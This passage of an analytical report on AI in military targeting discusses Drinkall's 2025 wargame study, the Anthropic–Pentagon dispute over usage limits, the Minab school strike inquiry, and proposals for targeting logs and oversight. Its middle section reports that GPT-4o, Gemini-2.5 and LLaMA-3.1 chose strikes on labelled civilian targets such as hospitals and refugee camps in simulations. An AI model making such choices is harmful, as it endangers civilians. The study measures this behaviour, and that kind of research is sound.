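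Testers can also compare systems with each other rather than against correct answers. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) compared three language models this way, counting clear violations separately from choices that lawyers might defend.

### The 2025 experiment with language models

Drinkall, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1, chosen because their makers had links to the US defence department. He ran each model through 30 simulated crises, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. All the crises started from the same air conflict scenario, with only the region changed.

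In each simulation, the same model controlled six fictional countries for 14 turns. On each turn, it chose up to three actions for every country from a list of 30, gave its reasons and then received a summary of what the other countries had done. Half of the listed actions were strikes, five each on military, civilian and "dual-use" targets. Dual-use targets, such as ports and power stations, serve both soldiers and civilians. The rest of the list included messages, cyber operations and shows of force.

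Drinkall used four measures. The civilian target rate is the average number of strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and he treats these strikes as apparent breaches of the principle of distinction. The dual-use target rate counts strikes that could be lawful but need a careful assessment of proportionality and precautions. The other two estimate the average civilian harm per civilian or dual-use strike and the harm from the worst such strike in each simulation. To calculate them, he gave each type of target a casualty figure averaged from three real attacks. These figures range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area, with 210 for a hospital.

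| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any strike on a civilian target | 67% | About 33% | 17% |
| Civilian targets struck per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use targets struck per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Estimated casualties per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| The same, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

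Every model struck civilian targets in some simulations. LLaMA-3.1 did so in significantly more simulations than GPT-4o or Gemini-2.5, and the gap between those two could be due to chance. LLaMA-3.1 also had the highest estimated harm from its worst single strike, but only the difference from GPT-4o was statistically significant. The models did not differ significantly in how often they struck dual-use targets. For all three, estimated harm per strike rose as the crisis went on.

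The region made little difference to strikes on civilian targets but affected some dual-use strikes. Gemini-2.5 chose 1.8 times as many dual-use strikes in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, although the scenario was otherwise the same. Testers can detect this kind of inconsistency without agreeing on what a proportionate attack is.

The percentages in the first row are shares of simulations, not of decisions. In each simulation, six countries take three actions on each of 14 turns, making 252 decisions. Even LLaMA-3.1 selected a civilian target in only about 1.4% of its decisions, and Gemini-2.5 did so in about 0.4%. An officer who asked either model for one recommendation would therefore be much less likely to receive an unlawful one than the first row might suggest.

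The violations also came in clusters. Gemini-2.5 struck 27 civilian targets, all in five of its 30 simulations. If the same number of strikes had been spread at random over all its choices, about 18 simulations would have contained at least one. For a tester applying the 3/n rule, Gemini-2.5's 7,560 choices therefore count as little more than 30 independent trials. Thirty simulations without a violation would have shown only that fewer than about one in ten contain one.

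Drinkall cautions that the design may have encouraged violence, since half the available actions were strikes. He also had no human players for comparison, and military officers given the same list of actions might have struck civilian targets too. The casualty figures are rough and useful only for comparing models. They cannot show that a strike was disproportionate, because the experiment assigned no military advantage to weigh against the harm.

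The experiment also labelled its targets clearly, with terms such as "refugee camp" and "civilian hospital", so it tested which targets a model would choose, not whether it could recognise them. At Minab the label was wrong, and a model that never picked a target marked as a school could still have recommended the school there.

Some researchers test a model's choices more directly by giving it unlawful orders and counting its refusals. Drinkall cites such work by Mavi and colleagues but considers it insufficient, because a model that refuses an openly illegal order might still drift towards unlawful targets over several turns.

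All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, and Drinkall doesn't claim that his results predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. Newer models might do much better, but the tests that companies usually run before deciding that a model is safe to sell won't show whether they do. According to Shoker and Dorsey, those tests don't cover international law or military decision support. Outside researchers could repeat Drinkall's simulations with any model on public sale, but they would need the government's permission to test a version adapted for classified work.

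### Who may set limits on a model and test it

The dispute between Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and the Pentagon is partly about who decides what a model is fit to do. The Arms Control Association reports that a January 2026 order directed the Pentagon to adopt a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

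The government can reasonably object to a private company deciding which lawful operations a military may carry out. Commanders are responsible for their attacks, and they can't plan operations that rely on a tool its supplier might switch off. CSIS wants the military to own its targeting software, partly to protect the military from decisions by chief executives. In September 2026, a US appeals court upheld the supply-chain label and accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A month earlier, a court in California had found that a parallel label under another law unconstitutionally punished the company for its speech.

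But "any lawful use" doesn't specify which uses are lawful. Whether an army may let a model choose targets alone depends partly on how often the model would choose civilians, which has to be tested. A supplier that considers its model unfit for the job is making a moral claim and a technical one, and the military could test the technical claim.

The parties may define "autonomous weapon" differently. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, uses the dispute to argue that the Pentagon should update its definitions. If an operator chooses a truck as the target and the drone loses contact but finishes the attack, the drone falls outside the directive's definition, but a company might read a ban on "fully autonomous weapons" as covering it.

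Trump's June memorandum shifted control further towards the government. Besides restricting changes to a model, it bars any company from being able to disable or degrade a system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, subject to temporary waivers. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a company could not withdraw a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns about how the military was using it.

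The government's own testing matters more because a supplier that discovers a serious fault can only report it and ask for permission to act. The memorandum gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to write standard methods for testing AI, but they may keep some of the methods classified. The memorandum doesn't require anyone outside the government to check the test results.

Neither Anthropic nor the military could test the whole system well alone. Anthropic knows how it trained Claude and where the model tends to fail, while the military holds the classified data and knows how officers use the answers. A contract could assign the tests to an independent team. It could also set deadlines for the company to report faults and for the government to respond, while leaving the government in control of operations.

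Shoker and Dorsey think the argument over such limits distracts from a larger gap. They say refusing to supply fully autonomous weapons is a low bar because it leaves out the decision-support tools that companies are already helping to build. Anthropic's limit would not have applied to the strike on the school in Minab, where people approved the target. Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove before deployment that such tools can work within the law, and companies to disclose enough about their models for states to do so.

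## Records and investigations after an attack

Tests before a war can only estimate how often a targeting system will go wrong. After an attack, investigators can find out what actually happened, provided that someone kept the evidence and lets them see it. To judge whether a force kept the law, an outsider would need to know:

- how many strikes used AI, and for what
- what the software recommended, and from which data
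- who changed or approved the recommendation, and what they knew
- whom the strike killed or injured, and whether they were civilians

Little of this is public for most of the documented cases:

| Case | Number of attacks using the system | What the system showed | Who approved, and what they knew | Who was harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | No total | Public, from the ship's data tapes | Public | Public |
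| Patriot, 2003 | 11 engagements, by Hawley's count | Public in summary | Partly public, with conflicting accounts of the F/A-18 | Public |
| Maven in Somalia and Syria | Secret | One detection at Barisha, described in a book | Partly public for Barisha, after a lawsuit | Disputed |
| Kargu-2, Libya | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gaza | Secret | Anonymous officers and a partial IDF description | Anonymous officers | Incomplete, with civilian status in dispute |
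| "Terminator Mode" test, Ukraine, 2024 | Ten drones, by the developer's account | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Minab, 2026 | Only totals for all targets struck | Anonymous officials | Anonymous officials | Public, but not from the United States |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Unknown | Code and pictures from the wreckage | Unknown | Public |

The two oldest cases are the best documented. In 1988 the Pentagon published a report that contradicted its own crew and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Pentagon had strong reasons to explain itself, since nobody could hide the loss of an airliner with 290 people aboard. The British crew killed in 2003 had a government that could hold its own inquiry, whereas a farm labourer in Syria has much less power to get an answer.

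### The missing denominator

Calculating an error rate from a list of known mistakes requires the number of AI-assisted strikes. The overall totals from the Iran war do not supply that number. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total at 13,000 targets by the one-month mark. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) quotes a sworn declaration that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer gave in a lawsuit in June. He stated that a version of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had contributed to work in Maven that sent "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours".

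Neither figure is a count of AI-assisted strikes. "Assisted" could mean that software found the target, that it ranked a target people had found years earlier, or only that an officer looked at the target in Maven. Suppose investigators confirm that 20 strikes hit the wrong building. If software helped choose all 13,000 targets, the error rate is about 0.15%. If it proposed only 500, including all 20 mistakes, the rate is 4%. The true number of mistakes may also be higher, because investigators can count only the ones they hear about.

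People who think AI protects civilians have a similar problem. A list of accurate strikes doesn't show a benefit unless someone compares them with similar strikes made without AI, and a careless comparison can mislead. For example, an army might use software mostly against fixed sites and rely on people to find moving vehicles:

| | Strikes with AI | Wrong | Strikes without AI | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
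| Fixed sites | 900 | 9 (1%) | 200 | 2 (1%) |
| Moving vehicles | 100 | 5 (5%) | 800 | 40 (5%) |
| All strikes | 1,000 | 14 (1.4%) | 1,000 | 42 (4.2%) |

AI made no difference to mistakes for either kind of target, although it appears from the totals to have cut them by two thirds. Judging AI's effect was even harder for Shabibi in Somalia, where nobody outside the military could say which strikes had used Maven.

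An army can make more mistakes even with a lower error rate if it strikes more targets. If it strikes 100 targets and gets 3% wrong, it makes three mistakes. If software helps it strike 1,000 targets and it gets 1% wrong, it makes ten.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, a proposal in Congress, would let the defence secretary waive a ban on autonomous killing only under extraordinary circumstances, and only if the weapon's error rate was no higher than that of a human operator doing similar work. To show this, the Pentagon would need reliable records of errors by both the weapon and human operators.

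### How an assessment can miss the dead

After a strike, American forces carry out a battle damage assessment in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target. At Minab, staff completed both stages within a week, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, a summary of CNN's reporting. These questions are badly suited to finding an error like the one at Minab, because if planners choose the wrong building and the missile hits it, the answer to both is yes.

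In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review everything known about the strike, including satellite images and other intelligence. This review almost always follows a noteworthy strike, but as of early July nobody had ordered one for the Minab school bombing. CNN's sources gave two explanations, which could both be true, though only the first is a reason to delay the review. One source said the review could not run at the same time as the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA review undercut President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job.

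Much of the evidence used to assess a strike comes from the air. A drone's camera can't see through a roof or into rubble, and analysts often judge the result from the same footage that persuaded them to attack. If they mistook a woman for a man before the strike, they will probably count a dead man afterwards. Just Security recounts that an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, including seven children and an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into his car. People who knew the aid worker could have said what was in the jugs. Its *Questions to Investigate U.S. Drone Strike in Kabul* notes that the Pentagon publicly defended the strike in the days that followed.

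Disputes about who is a civilian can keep mistakes out of the records. Suppose an army attacks 1,000 people whom software has marked as militants, but 100 of them are not militants. If the army counts all 1,000 as militants, its records will show 1,000 correct identifications. Investigators can find the 100 errors only by checking the dead against other evidence, such as employment records or interviews with neighbours.

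Militaries also reject many claims of civilian harm, sometimes because the evidence is incomplete rather than because it contradicts them. Central Command rejected the claim about the van at Barisha without interviewing its surviving passenger. If 50 strikes harm civilians, witnesses report 30 of them and the military accepts ten of those reports, the official total is ten. The military may file the other 20 reports as rejected, and a reader could easily mistake them for false claims.

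### Counting the dead at Minab

Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* contrasts the Pentagon's silence with the list of names and ages that Airwars compiled from open sources and published. Airwars (2026) reports at least 95 wounded in addition to the 157 dead. As of June, the United States had not officially admitted harming civilians.

The United States has offered no list of the dead to compare with the count of 157, so the lack of an official count does not reflect a disagreement about evidence. The Iranian authorities have offered a list. The Minab prosecutor's final count, reported in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), is 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Airwars named 123 children and five parents. The children may include some who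 were not pupils, and a parent who taught at the school could appear in either category. Researchers can settle such differences person by person because they have two lists of names, which they could not do with the early Iranian figure of "at least 175".

Counting civilian deaths by name is slow, and the count is more complete where families can speak and records survive. In Somalia, where names are harder to collect, Airwars counts at least 92 civilian deaths, compared with the five that US Africa Command had acknowledged by 2023.

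The Pentagon has meanwhile reduced its ability to count civilian harm. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to The Intercept (2026). The Pentagon also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found the department had not fully implemented any of the required civilian-harm measures. An AI assistant could help nine people sort thousands of reports, but if it draws on the same databases as the targeting software, it may dismiss a true report because the building that was hit is still listed as military.

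### The US inquiry into Minab

A US official told Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the site of the school. By 5 March, Reuters was reporting that an initial internal inquiry had found US forces likely responsible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation, and the Pentagon assigned it to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named.

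Members of Congress say the general submitted an initial version of the investigation in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. On 19 May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). He also called it "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base, though satellite images show that a wall had separated the school from the base for about ten years.

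In June, Trump said that "mistakes are made" and that a report could come out within a day, but he also said he did not think the missile was American. Reader Supported News' *Pentagon*, a reprint of an NBC News story, raised the possibility that the Pentagon would classify the findings and never release them. In July, a Pentagon official told Reuters that the investigation was still going on. A US official told CNN that it was delayed because the mistakes went back years and investigators needed to look further into the causes.

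That justifies some of the delay, since a hurried report might have blamed whoever last handled the old record, but it doesn't explain what happened in the autumn. On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect publication before the midterm elections on 3 November, and that the report had been nearly finished for months. Bloomberg's sources were unnamed, but their account fits the dates members of Congress had already given.

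The report seems not to have been released by early December, after the elections and more than nine months after the strike. For most of that time it has been with Central Command, whose officers it examines. Choosing a general from outside the command protected the investigation's independence but gave him no power to publish the report.

### What Congress has asked for

Within two weeks of the strike, on 12 March, more than 120 Democrats in Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask how the military was limiting civilian casualties and what part AI played in choosing targets, according to *Democrats ask Pentagon about Iran school strike and role of AI* (2026), an NBC News story. The leaders of the House committee that oversees the military did not know how forces were using AI against Iran, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*.

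In July, more than two dozen Democratic senators sent a letter giving the administration a week to disclose the findings of its investigation into the strike on a school in Iran. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, report that the senators wanted an unclassified version and a plan naming the specific changes that would prevent another such strike. The letter was not legally binding, and the Pentagon missed the deadline.

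The Senate's draft defence bill would let Hegseth's office spend no more than 25% of its travel money until he hands over unredacted investigations of several attacks, with the supporting documents, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). He would have to give these documents to Congress but would not have to publish them. The attacks include Minab and three strikes in Yemen in April 2025, one of which killed at least 70 people at a port. Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls’ School Strike* (2026) presents the threat as a sign of frustration in both parties. The limit would take effect only if it survives negotiations with the House and the bill becomes law, which usually happens in December or January.

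*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026), published the day before the elections, sets out what members should ask defence officials about the use of AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Officials can answer broad questions on either subject by assuring members that humans make the final decision. They would find it harder to give a general answer if a member asked how many of the 13,000 targets software had proposed, or who had the authority to delay a strike because a record was out of date. Another useful question, from Just Security, is how much time, information and independence an operator needs for approval to work as a safeguard.

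### What a useful log would hold

Several bills before Congress would require records. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would require audits of high-consequence uses of AI. Senator Adam Schiff's would make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. The Senate's defence bill would create a repository of failures by autonomous weapons and military AI.

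Just Security objects that the bills give little guidance on what information is needed to reconstruct a decision, and that few of them require reports of civilian harm or of people relying too much on software. A repository of failures also records mistakes without the total number of uses, so it cannot show how often the software fails. Minab might not qualify for it, since Palantir maintains that its software was not at fault.

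A useful log would cover every proposed target, including those that officers rejected. It would follow the target through the phases of the targeting cycle, which POGO, a group that monitors the US government, has used to organise questions about American strikes on boats. For each target the log would need to hold:

- the source record and the date when someone last confirmed it
- the software version, its settings, and exactly what it displayed, including any warnings
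- what each person opened, changed and approved, and when
- the expected military advantage and civilian harm, with reasons
- the result of the strike, and any later reports of harm

People should be able to add corrections to the records but not overwrite earlier entries. Storage would not be an obstacle, because at ten megabytes per target, the records for 13,000 targets would take up 130 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone.

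Suppose a missile destroys a building that an army listed as a naval store, and local doctors report that it was a clinic and that 11 people died. The log contains these entries:

| When | Entry |
|---|---|
| 25 days before | The platform imports the record. Its use was last confirmed nine years ago, and the database carries a notice to recheck it. |
| 8 days before | The software ranks the building 212th of 1,000 targets. Its screen does not display the notice. |
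| 8 days before | An analyst opens the database record, notice included, for 40 seconds, then confirms the target without opening a recent image. |
| 2 days before | A senior officer approves 60 targets in nine minutes. The summary reads "12 records overdue for review" but does not list them. |
| Day of strike | The missile hits the building. |
| 1 day after | An assessor watches the drone video and enters "target destroyed, no civilians seen". |

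An investigator can now separate several failures that would otherwise look like one. The software's designers failed to carry the notice over from the database. The analyst had the notice on screen and confirmed the target anyway, which is strong evidence of a failure to verify. The senior officer spent an average of nine seconds on each target. He knew that 12 of the 60 records were overdue but not that this building's record was one of them, so a court considering recklessness would want to know why he didn't ask. The assessor's entry shows only that nobody was visible from above.

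The investigator would still have to interview people. The analyst may have telephoned a colleague who vouched for the building, and a log of mouse clicks would not include that call. The log alone also could not show that the store had become a clinic, and someone had to learn that from the doctors. But the investigator could search the log for every other target with a hidden notice and warn commanders before they attacked those too.

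In the Minab case, a log of what each officer's screen displayed would quickly show whether the warnings about old intelligence appeared in Maven or only in separate databases. But it would not include the analyst's 2019 note, which was in an unconnected tool.

Officers might respond to such a log by leaving an image open for ten minutes without looking at it, or by writing the same stock reason for every strike. A military might also use the log to blame the last person who clicked "approve" and ignore the superior who set the pace. The log should therefore include orders about how many targets to produce and how quickly.

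### Secrecy and closed review

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. If Israel published the signs that raise a person's score in Lavender, militants would avoid them. If the United States released every image it used, Iran could work out what American satellites can see and which decoys fool them. Naming an informant could get the informant killed. The war with Iran was still going on in late November, so these risks were real.

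The reasons for secrecy do not apply equally to all the information outsiders want. An enemy learns almost nothing useful from the number of strikes in which software proposed the target, or from an admission that a missile hit a school when television has already shown the ruins. The Pentagon's declaration about Grok also shows that the department will publicly describe AI's part in targeting when a court case gives it a reason to. A sensible division would be to publish totals, acknowledged deaths and the causes of confirmed mistakes, and to restrict sources, images and software settings to people with security clearance.

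Those people could be judges, inspectors or legislators. Judges can examine secret evidence in private and order its release, but only if someone brings a case they are willing to hear. NPR had to sue to get even a redacted assessment of the Barisha strike. An inspector general can look into a department's files without waiting for a lawsuit, but the inspector's independence depends on leaders tolerating criticism. Legislators can cut a budget, but they have party loyalties and can't tell voters what they learned in a secret briefing. Gillibrand's bill would let the Pentagon delay telling Congress about some high-consequence uses of AI when immediate disclosure could endanger national security.

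In an interview with Responsible Statecraft, a critic of Israel's targeting systems said that policymakers and the public needed to press Israel on what its human review involves in practice. The IDF could let a judge or inspector with security clearance examine a sample of its target files without publishing any of them.

Closed review could supply the missing figures, although it would not satisfy a family that wants to know why its child died, and the public would have to trust the reviewer. An inspector with access to complete logs could pick 300 of the 13,000 strikes at random and check whether someone had adequately verified each target. If 15 had no adequate check, the sample rate would be 5%, and the true rate would probably be between about 3% and 8%, or roughly 400 to 1,050 strikes. Because the sample is random, it would include attacks that nobody complained about and strikes that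 hit real military targets although nobody had checked them.
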